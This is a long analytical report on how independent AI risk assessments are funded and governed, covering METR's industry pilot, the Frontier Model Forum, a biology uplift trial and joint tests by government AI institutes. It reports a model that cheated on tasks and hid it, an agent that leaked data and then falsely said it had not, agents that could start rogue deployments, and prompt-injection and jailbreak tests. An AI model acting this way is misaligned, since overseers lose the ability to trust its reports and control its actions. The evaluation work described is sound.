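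There are good reasons for each of these choices. An assessor should be careful with claims it cannot defend, and a comparison based on unequal evidence would have been misleading, as the case of Rein's work at Anthropic suggests. But an assessor that needed nothing from the companies might have chosen differently, and METR does not claim otherwise. It says it stands by its conclusions even after accounting for these pressures.

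The report also doesn't compare the companies, so it doesn't put commercial pressure on any one of them. If METR had found that agents at one company were much more likely to get away with a rogue deployment, that company might have lost customers. Instead, each company can agree that the industry has a problem and assume that it is mostly at the other three. The lack of comparisons probably made companies more willing to participate.

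Despite its restraint, METR was willing to criticize a participant publicly while the report was still pending. On 8 May, eleven days before the public report, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's argument that the risk from its models automating research and development was very low. In the original version of the review, METR said it did not think Anthropic had adequately supported this conclusion.

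### How a silent exit could bias the conclusion

Any company could leave the pilot for any reason, without public notice, at any time before it approved the release of its non-public information. Because the private reports came before that approval, a company could withdraw after reading METR's findings about it, and the public might never know it had taken part.

Suppose six companies enter an assessment of this kind and two of them have serious problems. The four sound companies stay to the end, while each of the other two has an even chance of leaving after reading its private report. There is a one in four chance that both leave. The assessor would then publish an accurate report on four companies without serious problems, and readers would think much better of the industry than it deserves. There is a one in two chance that exactly one leaves, in which case readers would see serious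 problems at one company in five when the true figure is one in three.

The bias could also run the other way. A company might leave because its lawyers were worried about trade secrets, or because it was most reluctant to describe its best safeguards. If the most careful company withdrew for such a reason, the published assessment would be too pessimistic. Readers who do not know whether any company has left cannot correct for either bias.

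METR's conclusion that agents plausibly could start small rogue deployments rests on evidence from the companies that stayed, so it would remain true even if a riskier company had dropped out. Its conclusion that agents could not make a deployment highly robust is more vulnerable, because a single company with weaker security or a more capable model could be an exception. A departure would not affect this second conclusion for the four named participants, but the conclusion may not hold for the industry as a whole. Even without departures, it would not have covered developers that never took part, and for loss of control the weakest company may matter more than the average one.

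Nobody has shown that a company left. METR's description of its partnerships lists Amazon among the companies with which it has piloted risk assessments, but Amazon is not in the report. The listing could easily refer to separate work and is not evidence that Amazon withdrew, but outsiders have no way to determine the reason for the discrepancy.

The option to leave can also affect an assessment when every company stays. It gives the assessor a reason to soften a criticism or accept a redaction, because if a company left, the assessor would lose the company's evidence too. METR's account of its own restraint is consistent with this, though METR attributes the restraint to its working relationships in general. But all four companies stayed to the end of an assessment whose conclusion was uncomfortable for them, which is some evidence that they were not prepared to leave over every unwelcome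 finding.

The simplest remedy would be to announce the participants at the start. Less demanding options would be to publish only how many companies began and how many finished, or to let companies leave freely until testing starts but not after they have seen their results. Any of these would have made the report more informative, but might also have led one or more companies to decline the invitation. METR let companies withdraw without public disclosure because it wanted to preserve good relations in a process that nobody had tried before. That was reasonable for a pilot, but a regular assessment that governments or insurers relied on would need stricter rules on withdrawal.

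### Who paid

METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research*. More broadly, it says it has not accepted funding from AI companies. *Why donate?* states that METR cannot take donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. The four participants therefore paid no fee and had none to divide among themselves. They did bear the cost of their own staff's time and of the access they provided.

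METR also receives many free tokens, the units of text by which developers charge for the use of their models. It uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Nobody has published a figure for their value. Losing one company's tokens would not bankrupt METR, but it would make some of its other work more expensive. METR could not buy access to unreleased models, and its dependence on developers for that access is probably more important than the tokens' cash value.

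Donors provide most of METR's money. Its first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative at the conference organisation TED. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), about $17 million of the about $38 million for a joint project with the research organisation RAND was for METR. METR also names as donors the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard and Sijbrandij foundations, and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. Other money has come from pooled funds such as those of Longview Philanthropy, through recommendations by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and from Britain's AI Security Institute. A contract to advise the European AI Office provides a small part of METR's income.

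In 2026, METR announced $71 million in new commitments over six months, as reported in Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted*. This is a large sum for a non-profit that, at the end of 2025, was seeking about $5 million for each of its three main lines of work. METR's list of supporters omits amounts, so it does not show who made most of the new commitments.

Protos gave that figure in an article about an allegation by Kevin Bass, a Substack writer. Bass claimed that METR depended indirectly, through the philanthropic organisations Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, on Anthropic shares connected with Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Protos said it had not checked the claim. METR does not name either organisation in its list of supporters, though it also thanks many unnamed others. Moskovitz has said that his Anthropic shares are entirely in his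 foundation and bring him no personal benefit.

Whether or not that allegation is true, an assessor that refuses a company's fees can still have a financial interest in the company's success. For example, a foundation might hold $100 million of a developer's shares and give $2 million a year to an assessor. If a harsh report lowered the share price by 5 percent, the foundation would lose $5 million, more than twice its annual gift. Even if the foundation never mentioned this to the assessor, the assessor would know who its donors were. METR's rule for donors covers employees but not investors. Its conflict-of-interest policy commits it to reducing conflicts where possible and disclosing the rest in its reports. A published list of large donors and the amounts they gave would make compliance easier to check.

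Donations also made joint work easier, because developers did not have to agree on how to split a bill, and a company that stayed out could not be accused of leaving the others to pay for it. Instead, some of the world's richest companies were free-riding on philanthropists and a few public bodies, which were paying to examine a risk those companies had created. Despite the money it had raised, METR was struggling to hire enough researchers, its founder and chief executive, Beth Barnes, who previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, has said, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*.

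### The GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation

About five weeks after the Frontier Risk Report, METR published an evaluation of one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, under much more restrictive terms. OpenAI gave METR access to the model before release, including its raw chain of thought and a version without some of its safeguards. METR signed a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post before METR could publish it.

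METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model can complete half the time. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated cheating, which it detected more often in this model than in any public model it had tested with the same software. Counting cheating as failure gave about 11.3 hours, with a plausible range of 5 to 40. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. Leaving out the affected attempts gave 71 hours, with a range of 13 to 11,400. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

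METR nevertheless concluded, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, that the model was not far beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. The approval terms could have mattered most here, because OpenAI had the legal right to stop METR from publishing conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. The two sides had an informal understanding that the review would only check for confidential material, and METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone. But that understanding would have given METR little protection if OpenAI had enforced the contract. METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight that the public could rely on.

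The published post described an OpenAI model that cheated frequently and sometimes concealed what it had done, so a company's right of approval does not necessarily produce a soft report. In the four-company pilot, METR was free to publish and still held back some claims, so the contract terms are only a partial guide to how frank an assessor will be. The terms make a difference when the two sides disagree. The pilot's terms allowed METR to publish an industry-wide conclusion even if all four companies disliked it, while the June terms allowed OpenAI to block an unwelcome conclusion if the evidence for it was not public.

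The evaluation also illustrates why METR wanted to assess companies. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had found and reported the model's bad behaviour, since this suggested that the company would notice something worse. But if a future model appeared to misbehave less often, it might have improved or just become better at avoiding detection. METR said that a traditional test before release cannot distinguish between these possibilities, because doing so requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

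Anthropic, too, kept approval rights after the pilot. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed part of its August risk report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could veto publication of the review and redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. They had agreed to the work before Anthropic announced new arrangements for independent evaluators, and expected later reviews to have different terms.

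### The private reports and the planned repeat

Little is known about what the companies did with their private reports. None of the four is known to have published its report or attributed a particular change to it. OpenAI continued to use at least the pilot's questionnaire, giving METR updated answers for the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation. Anthropic was correcting weaknesses as Rein found them, including one within a day, but these came from his separate work, not the private report.

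A private report can still be useful. Staff who have been asking for better monitoring can show it to their managers, and a company can act on a criticism without publicly admitting to it. But outsiders cannot tell whether a company fixed everything or ignored the report. The agreements may have included a duty to respond, but METR's published summary of the terms does not include one. A later report could at least record which of the earlier problems remained.

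METR tentatively planned to run a similar process in late 2026, and 80,000 Hours reported that it would do so with any willing companies. By early December, no second industry-wide report was public, and METR's page for donors still listed only the pilot. METR had worked on other assessments, including an investigation of the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face and new work inside OpenAI. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) came out in November but covered public models, and METR's assessment of research at Anthropic that month covered only that company.

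METR may still repeat the pilot. The pilot took about three months from the start of its assessment window to publication, so a repeat that began in November would probably not produce a public report until February 2027. If that report covers fewer companies, readers will need to know whether METR left out the missing companies, or whether they declined the invitation or withdrew after seeing their results.

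## Pooled industry money and a laboratory trial of biological risk

METR had to look inside companies to assess their use of agents, but some shared risks are easier to study from outside. To find out whether chatbots help beginners do dangerous laboratory work, researchers mainly need a laboratory, beginners and commercially available models. Several developers can jointly pay for one study and all use the result, instead of each hiring its own assessor.

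### The Frontier Model Forum

The main channel for such money is the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. According to the Forum's *Our mission*, members' fees pay for its work and members' representatives make up its board. A company that wants to join must show that it can build or deploy frontier models and has a process for assessing their safety. It must also promise to help fund the Forum's safety work for at least three years, according to the Forum's *Membership*.

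The Forum is small compared with its members. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists operating revenue of $2 million in fiscal 2024 and $3 million in fiscal 2025. Much of the Forum's work is technical guidance, but it also helps members share what they know. In March 2025, members signed an agreement to exchange information about weaknesses in models, threats to them and dangerous capabilities.

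More recently, the Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, open for comment until 21 December 2026, proposed a common scale for rating jailbreaks that unlock hacking skills. Assessors score how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it covers, and how easy it is to use and to discover. The Forum plans to check whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings. If they do, the scale could make joint evaluation easier, because two companies could compare findings without first having to agree on whose scale to use.

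### The AI Safety Fund

In October 2023, the Forum's four founding companies and several philanthropic donors set up the AI Safety Fund to pay for independent research. The donors were the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* puts the total at more than $10 million, while the annual report puts it at $12 million. The Forum does not disclose how much each company or donor gave.

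At first an outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, ran the Fund. A committee of independent experts, company experts and people with grantmaking experience helped it, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*. In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Forum took over the Fund. The Fund's managers now answer to a board of company representatives, including those from the four companies that gave money.

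The first round of grants gave $4 million to 12 recipients that the Fund had approached itself. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, they could study only models that developers had already deployed. The second round gave more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients chosen from over 100 proposals. The calls for proposals went out while Meridian was in charge, but the Forum made the awards in November 2025. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* mentions a "rigorous review process" but does not name the reviewers, so it is unclear how much say the companies had. The list of projects does not suggest that the companies steered the money away from awkward subjects, since it includes Apollo Research's work on detecting scheming agents and a University of Illinois project on whether agents can carry out cyberattacks.

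The Fund's best-known product is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about practical problems in virus research, many of them with photographs. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio developed it, and any AI developer's safety team can use it. Another grantee, Nemesys Insights, wrote roughly 1,000 prompts on bacterial weapons. Pooled money suits this kind of work because a test costs the same to write however many companies use it.

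The two rounds totaled about $9.2 million. By Brundage and colleagues' estimates, that would pay for at most nine audits in which auditors gather direct evidence inside a company, so the Fund is far too small to replace assessments of individual developers.

### A trial with 153 beginners

Good scores on virology questions do not prove that a model can help someone in a laboratory. A beginner may not know what to ask, may not notice a wrong answer, or may be clumsy with the equipment. Active Site, a research non-profit formerly called Panoplia Laboratories, tested whether a model can help beginners in the laboratory by running a randomised controlled trial, which randomly selects who receives the help being tested (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*).

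The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. The researchers assigned 76 of them to use only the internet, with AI tools blocked, and 77 to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Everyone first had four hours of training in using AI. They then worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions, with a fully equipped laboratory and a list of goals but no instructions for reaching them.

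The trial had five tasks, all with low-risk materials. Three of them (growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus) were the core steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was whether a participant completed all three. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* also gives the results for each task.

| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
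|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Four people with AI and five without it completed the core tasks. With so few successes, the trial provides little evidence about whether AI helps. The researchers had expected success rates of about 40 percent with AI and 19 percent without it, and had recruited enough people to detect a gap of that size. At the rates they observed, they had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

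Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95 percent credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If 10 in 100 beginners would succeed with the internet alone, the best guess is that 14 would succeed with AI, but anything from 7 to 26 is plausible. The researchers added this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than a test they had planned. The estimate is consistent with another result, that the AI group got further at 21 of the 22 steps into which the researchers had divided the work. The trial gives fairly good evidence against a very large effect in these conditions but does not rule out a moderate one.

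The models helped much less than their scores on written tests had suggested. OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, had outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on questions in their own specialities. In the laboratory, models often gave participants the wrong DNA sequences or recommended the wrong materials. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to a model, though those who used AI more did not do noticeably better at growing cells.

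The models are also old now. The trial began with Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5, o3 and others of that generation. Participants got GPT-5 for about the last two weeks and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last five sessions. Newer models may give better advice, and people may have become better at using them. The trial also left out some of the hardest parts of real misuse, such as obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the separate steps. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

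### Money, models and the right to publish

The Frontier Model Forum, the Packard Foundation and Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics, funded the trial with grants. AI developers therefore paid for part of it indirectly, through their fees or donations to the Forum. The Forum's grant may not have come from the AI Safety Fund, because the Forum also makes grants directly and described the trial separately from the Fund's projects in its *Latest from the FMF*. Luca Righetti, a co-author who works at METR, puts the total cost at $1.9 million. Hong and colleagues do not say how the three funders split it.

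Staff from all six Forum members also helped with the study's design and operations, according to Hong and colleagues. The models ran without safety classifiers, the separate filters that block dangerous requests and answers. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that some models had their biosecurity safeguards removed for the experiment. An ordinary customer could not normally arrange this, so the developers concerned presumably did. The acknowledgements do not specify who supplied the access or whether anyone paid for it.

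The funders advised on the design but, according to Hong and colleagues, had no authority over it. They had more influence over publication, which a ten-person advisory board authorised after considering whether releasing the results would be dangerous. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had one representative on the board, and its members included Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director. The Forum had earlier called the board independent, although at best only most of its members were. The researchers declared no competing interests.

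There was good reason to have such a board, because a detailed account of how AI helped people make viruses could itself be dangerous. But if AI had helped a great deal, the board might have withheld the results for that reason, which would also have spared the industry very bad publicity. Outsiders would have had trouble telling whether concern about publicity had played any part. Since the result was fairly reassuring, the board did not have to decide whether to withhold it.

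### What preregistration and blinding can do

Preregistration means recording, before a trial begins, which result will count as the main one. This matters when a trial produces many results. Among participants who attended regularly, 79.7 percent of those with AI succeeded at growing cells, against 62.5 percent of those without it, a statistically significant difference. Researchers could have led with that result to get an alarming headline, or with DNA assembly, where the AI group did slightly worse, to please the industry. Because Hong and colleagues had registered the three core tasks as the main measure, readers would have noticed either choice.

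The scientists who judged the samples and analysed the data were blinded, meaning they did not know which group each participant was in, so they could not favour one group, even unconsciously. The participants knew whether they were using AI, and two coordinators who collected the samples also knew who was in each group. An independent statistician assigned the groups using a public source of random numbers, which made it hard for anyone to put the more able participants in one group.

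Blinding was especially useful when the researchers changed the threshold for success after the trial. They lowered the required amount of virus to a fifth of the original figure because they had supplied too little DNA for the original to be realistic. They made this change, and settled the details of their statistical analysis, before learning who was in which group, so they could not pick the threshold that gave the result they wanted.

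Neither method can show that the researchers asked the right question. A sponsor hoping for a low number could suggest a short trial, very difficult tasks and participants who are new to AI, and the researchers could then run that trial honestly. There is no sign that this happened. The researchers themselves forecast that AI would double the success rate, which would be odd if the trial had been designed to find nothing. Readers still have to trust that the funders' advice did not narrow the question, and that worse results would also have been published. The Forum announced the trial publicly in June 2025, which eases the second worry because people would have asked about missing results.

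### How the result affected judgements of risk

Before the results came out, Parry and colleagues, who work with the Forecasting Research Institute, asked 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) to predict them. The median forecast was that 27 percent of the AI group would complete the core tasks, but only about 5 percent did. The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate. Among the 65 people who answered a second survey after learning the results, the median estimate of the chance of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Most of them either lowered their estimate or left it unchanged.

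The trial's effect on developers' own decisions is less clear. According to *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to give significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds who want to make known chemical or biological weapons. This does not contradict the trial, which used older models. But Anthropic's assessment now focuses on whether a model can replace expert researchers or greatly speed up their work, and a trial with beginners cannot settle that.

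The trial also could not have measured how dangerous each developer's model was. Participants moved freely between the three companies' models, so the result applies only to the three together. As in METR's pilot, the lack of a comparison between models probably made it easier for competitors to support the work. But if the effect had been large, each company could have blamed the others' models, and deciding who should add safeguards and bear the cost would have required more research.

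Righetti argues in his post for METR that the industry needs such trials about twice a year. They are too slow to run before every release. This one took four people more than a year to set up and run, and developers released four new frontier models while the participants were still in the laboratory. Regular trials could instead show whether the quicker written tests are still a good guide. Most of the cost is fixed, so adding another company's model is cheap, and he suggests that developers could pool money for this. His plan assumes that a company can tighten safeguards after release if a trial turns out badly, which is impossible if the company has published its model for anyone to download.

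### A common fund for assessments

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, want developers to pool money for assessing their own models too. Their example is TÜV, the German inspection associations that began when more than 20 businessmen set up a body to inspect boilers after one exploded at a brewery in 1865. They suggest the Forum could start a similar fund for AI by expanding its AI Safety Fund.

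Each developer would contribute, for instance, 0.05 percent of its capital expenditure on general-purpose AI, most of which goes to long-lived assets such as data centres. A company spending $20 billion would pay $10 million, and one spending $100 billion would pay $50 million. The contribution would not depend on what the assessors found, and it would grow as the company grew. But its size would depend heavily on what counted as spending on general-purpose AI. A company whose data centres serve both its own models and outside customers could halve its bill by choosing how to divide the expense between them.

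The fund, not the developer, would choose and pay the assessor. Koivula and Tlaie propose that an independent non-profit run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society, and that assessors meet minimum standards. No assessor could stay with the same company indefinitely. Assessors would have a protected way to report interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions. Central payment has some experimental support, since it was part of a set of reforms that made pollution auditors in India report more accurately.

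The main weakness is that the companies could stop paying. Suppose five developers each give $20 million a year and one leaves after a damaging report. The assessor still gets its fee, but the fund loses a fifth of its income and may have to cancel other work. The fund's managers would then face the kind of pressure an auditor faces from a single client, and might prefer assessors who are less likely to upset the remaining four developers.

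Longer commitments would reduce this pressure. The Forum's three-year minimum for members is a modest example, and developers could go further by paying several years' contributions in advance. Public notice of any withdrawal would make leaving more embarrassing. Koivula and Tlaie hope that insurers will charge less to companies that accept credible assessments, which would give developers a financial reason to stay. They admit, though, that such large and widespread risks are hard to insure. A compulsory levy would deal with the problem more directly but would need a law.

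A fund can also lose its independent administrator. Koivula and Tlaie cite Meridian's management of the AI Safety Fund as a precedent for independent administration. Meridian had already announced its closure by the time their article appeared in July 2025, and the companies' own association took over the job. This matters even if nobody intended it. A new fund could avoid a repeat by naming an independent successor in advance.

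A fund for full assessments would also need the developers' permission to examine unreleased models and internal records. The AI Safety Fund avoided this difficulty by limiting its grants to research on deployed models.

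## Joint tests by government AI institutes

An industry fund loses money whenever a developer stops paying into it. Government institutes avoid this problem because taxes pay for them, but politicians can cut their budgets, replace their directors or discourage them from publishing.

### The network and its six principles

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in 2024. Its ten members are institutes and government offices from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, they confirmed a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and a narrower focus on how to measure AI, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. The United Kingdom took over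 as coordinator.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024) lists six aspects of a good risk assessment:

- **Actionable:** the result can guide a decision, for example because the assessor has defined in advance how much risk would call for new safeguards.
- **Transparent:** the assessor discloses methods and results as far as safety, privacy and trade secrets allow.
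- **Comprehensive:** the assessment covers a broad range of real harms, including those that appear only when many people use a system.
- **Multistakeholder:** companies, universities and civil society contribute, along with specialists in the risk concerned.
- **Iterative:** assessors repeat the work at regular intervals, before and after release.
- **Reproducible:** the documentation is good enough for another assessor to repeat the test.

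The statement commits members to very little. It says their cooperation "may" include joint risk assessments, and each member can adapt any assessment to its own laws and weigh risks against benefits in its own way. If the British institute found a model dangerous, France would have no duty to act on the finding.

### Three exercises, 2024 to 2025

The network's first exercise was a small pilot in November 2024, led by the American, British and Singaporean institutes. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B model on three benchmarks. The American institute ran one of the benchmarks in 14 languages and found that the model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), which reviews all three of the network's exercises.

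The second exercise, in February 2025, mainly tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore ran more than 6,000 translated prompts on two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. In Kiswahili, results for the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points. Another AI model scored the answers, and people checked the scores. The scoring model disagreed with the human checkers more than 5 percent of the time in six of the ten languages, including 18.9 percent in Japanese.

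The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents in two parts, one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and the other on hacking. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 158 tasks for the first part, half on fraud and half on leaks. The institutes translated these tasks from English into eight other languages. Some were openly malicious requests, such as finding a fake passport, which the agent was supposed to refuse. In others, the agent had to do a harmless job while ignoring a hidden instruction to send someone's private data to a stranger. A third group contained a hazard that nobody in the scenario had planted. For example, a user might ask the agent to post some tweets from a file, one of which included a password.

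The agents did poorly, passing about 40 percent of the tasks in English. That was slightly better than the average for the other languages, though English did not have the highest pass rate in every category. *International joint testing exercise*, a summary by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reports that the larger model passed about 57 percent in its best language and the smaller one about 35 percent. In the second exercise, where models only had to answer questions, the best pass rates were about 99 percent. The two exercises used different models and topics, so the comparison is only a rough sign that agents are harder to make safe than chatbots.

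Agents failed a task if they refused a harmless job and, in the tasks with accidental traps, if they could not use the tools. A 40 percent pass rate therefore does not mean that agents did something harmful in the other 60 percent of tasks. The pass rate combines harmful behavior, excessive caution and lack of skill, although these problems need different remedies.

### How scoring and settings changed the results

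Two AI models judged the agents' work, and people then checked their verdicts. On average, one judge disagreed with the human reviewers in about 23 percent of cases and the other in about 28 percent. In most languages the judges were more lenient than people, so scoring by a model alone would have made the agents look safer. Adan and colleagues note that disagreements were most frequent in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. This is not very surprising, since the developer of one judge claimed support only for English.

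The true rate of disagreement may be higher, because reviewers could see the judges' verdicts as they worked. Some may have accepted doubtful verdicts they would not have reached themselves. A more expensive design would have had people score a sample without seeing the judges' verdicts.

For the hacking tests, the British, Australian and EU institutes first ran two models with identical settings, then changed the settings one at a time. When they raised the temperature, which makes a model's answers more random, one model became less accurate and the other hardly changed. Doubling the amount of text each agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, produced almost no extra successes. The agents ran into faults in the test computers on 13 to 40 percent of the tasks they failed, so the scores may understate what the models could do. The tasks were still solvable, though, and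 a stronger agent would probably have worked around the faults.

These results matter for any joint evaluation in which developers agree to rely on one assessor. A company that can choose the temperature or the judge may be able to improve its score without making its model safer.

### Singapore and South Korea run the same test twice

The most recent joint test by members, published in June 2026, was a smaller project by Singapore and South Korea. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes 12 routine office and customer-service tasks, six designed by each institute. In one, an agent had to write welcome emails to new employees using their predecessors' files, which also contained passwords and health information, and nobody was trying to trick the agent into leaking anything.

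Both institutes tested the same three agents, asked the same scoring questions and used the same model as judge. But each built its own test software, to find out whether differences in the software affected the results. Each agent attempted every task ten times in each set-up. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent did the whole job correctly and mishandled no data.

| Agent | Singapore's tasks, run by Singapore | Singapore's tasks, run by Korea | Korea's tasks, run by Singapore | Korea's tasks, run by Korea |
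|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16.7% | 15.0% | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| B | 58.3% | 35.0% | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| C | 23.3% | 26.7% | 19.2% | 18.3% |

In five of the six pairs of results, the two figures are within five percentage points of each other. The exception is agent B on Singapore's tasks. It succeeded in 58.3 percent of runs in Singapore and 35.0 percent in Korea. A regulator that required success in half of these runs would have passed B in Singapore and failed it in Korea.

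The ranking was more stable on this measure, since B came first in all four columns. It was less stable when the institutes looked only at whether agents did the job correctly. On Korea's tasks, B met the most requirements when Singapore ran the test, but A did when Korea ran it. Baek and colleagues conclude that results are hard to reproduce with independently built software, even when the institutes try to align their methods. Reproducibility was one of the six aspects that the network, which includes both institutes, had agreed on in 2024.

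Reading what the agents did was at least as useful as comparing the scores. One agent handling a refund noted that it must not reveal the customer's internal risk rating, then revealed the rating and afterwards reported that it had not.

### Who ran the models

An institute can take part in a joint test without being able to repeat it. Adan and colleagues recorded what each member did in the three network exercises and found that the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. In the third exercise, Singapore and Britain led, while Australia, France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office ran some tests of their own. Canada and Kenya have no recorded model runs in any exercise. Kenya wrote ten new tasks about fraud, including phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran them and supplied the scoring method.

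The records do not show whether Canada and Kenya wanted a larger role, and the published reports may leave out some of what they did. Letting one institute run everything is cheaper and avoids the kind of discrepancy that Singapore and Korea found, but it leaves other members less able to check the result. If Kenya doubted a score in Kiswahili, it could reread the answers, but it might have to ask Singapore to rerun the test. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant have direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work.

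UK AISI's summary describes this division of labour but no common budget, so members seem to have contributed mainly in kind. This avoids disputes over how to divide costs, but gives the most influence to the institutes that can contribute the most.

### An American and British test before release

The pilot and the multilingual exercise used models that were already public. The American and British institutes went further by testing an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024. According to the joint report they published that November, the American institute tested the model's abilities in biology. Both institutes tested its hacking, software development and safeguards, using different materials. For hacking, the American institute used public challenges, while most of the British institute's challenges were private, so the model was less likely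 to have seen their answers in training.

Both institutes found that publicly known jailbreaks usually got around the model's built-in safeguards. Because they reached this conclusion separately, the evidence is stronger than if only one had tested the model. But Anthropic had given them access voluntarily, and neither institute had the power to stop the release.

### Agreement on method and decisions about release

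The network's exercises were even less connected to any release decision. UK AISI says that the third exercise was mainly meant to improve testing methods. The institutes did not name the models, so the results could not have helped a customer choose a product or a regulator restrict one.

The joint tests mainly helped the institutes decide how to run later ones. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network completed its first guidance for outside evaluators in 2026, covering how to choose benchmarks, draw out a model's best performance, keep records and make results comparable. The French institute advised evaluators with limited resources to begin by asking which decision a test will inform and what result would change it.

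This modest aim made cooperation easier. Governments can agree on how many times to run a task without agreeing on how much risk to accept, and no developer loses sales because of a finding about translation. The guidance could also help developers, since two companies that follow it would have fewer disagreements when they compare results. But they could agree on how to test and still not know who must delay a product when the results are bad.

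### Does public money make an assessor independent?

The American centre led part of the first exercise and did not take part in the third. It has changed its name twice and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), published on 8 November, describes a struggling institution. CAISSI receives $10 million a year. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute is now acting director. The centre has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

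CAISSI is officially an independent division of the Commerce Department. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to an office of the White House. Critics fear that the government could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

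The White House did not answer the agency's specific questions about CAISSI. It said in a statement that President Trump had formally established a Super Intelligence Force and asked his science advisers for a report on risks, and that he would ensure continued American leadership in the technology.

The account of the reporting line rests on two anonymous former government employees, and the Associated Press does not describe a case in which the White House changed a finding. The lack of publications is a more serious problem for outsiders, whatever the reason for it. If CAISSI tests a model and publishes nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether it found the model safe, found a danger that the developer fixed, or found a danger that someone did not want to discuss.

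The centre's $10 million budget is also a limit, because it would cover continuous access to only a few developers, according to Brundage and colleagues' cost estimate. The centre's role is unsettled too, since it might share the work with the standards body that developers are planning.

Britain's institute has about eight times as much money as the American centre, and it continues to publish. It has released accounts of the network's work and, in 2026, an engineering guide for evaluators. A publicly funded assessor can therefore be well resourced and fairly open, but public funding doesn't guarantee either, because the American centre is publicly funded too.

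A government may want a mild report because it wants its companies to stay ahead of foreign rivals, or because it has promised voters that AI will bring growth. These motives are weaker than a developer's interest in its own product, but a single government department can act on them without anyone else's agreement. Political interference would be harder if the government's AI institute had funding fixed for several years, a director with a set term, or a legal duty to publish.

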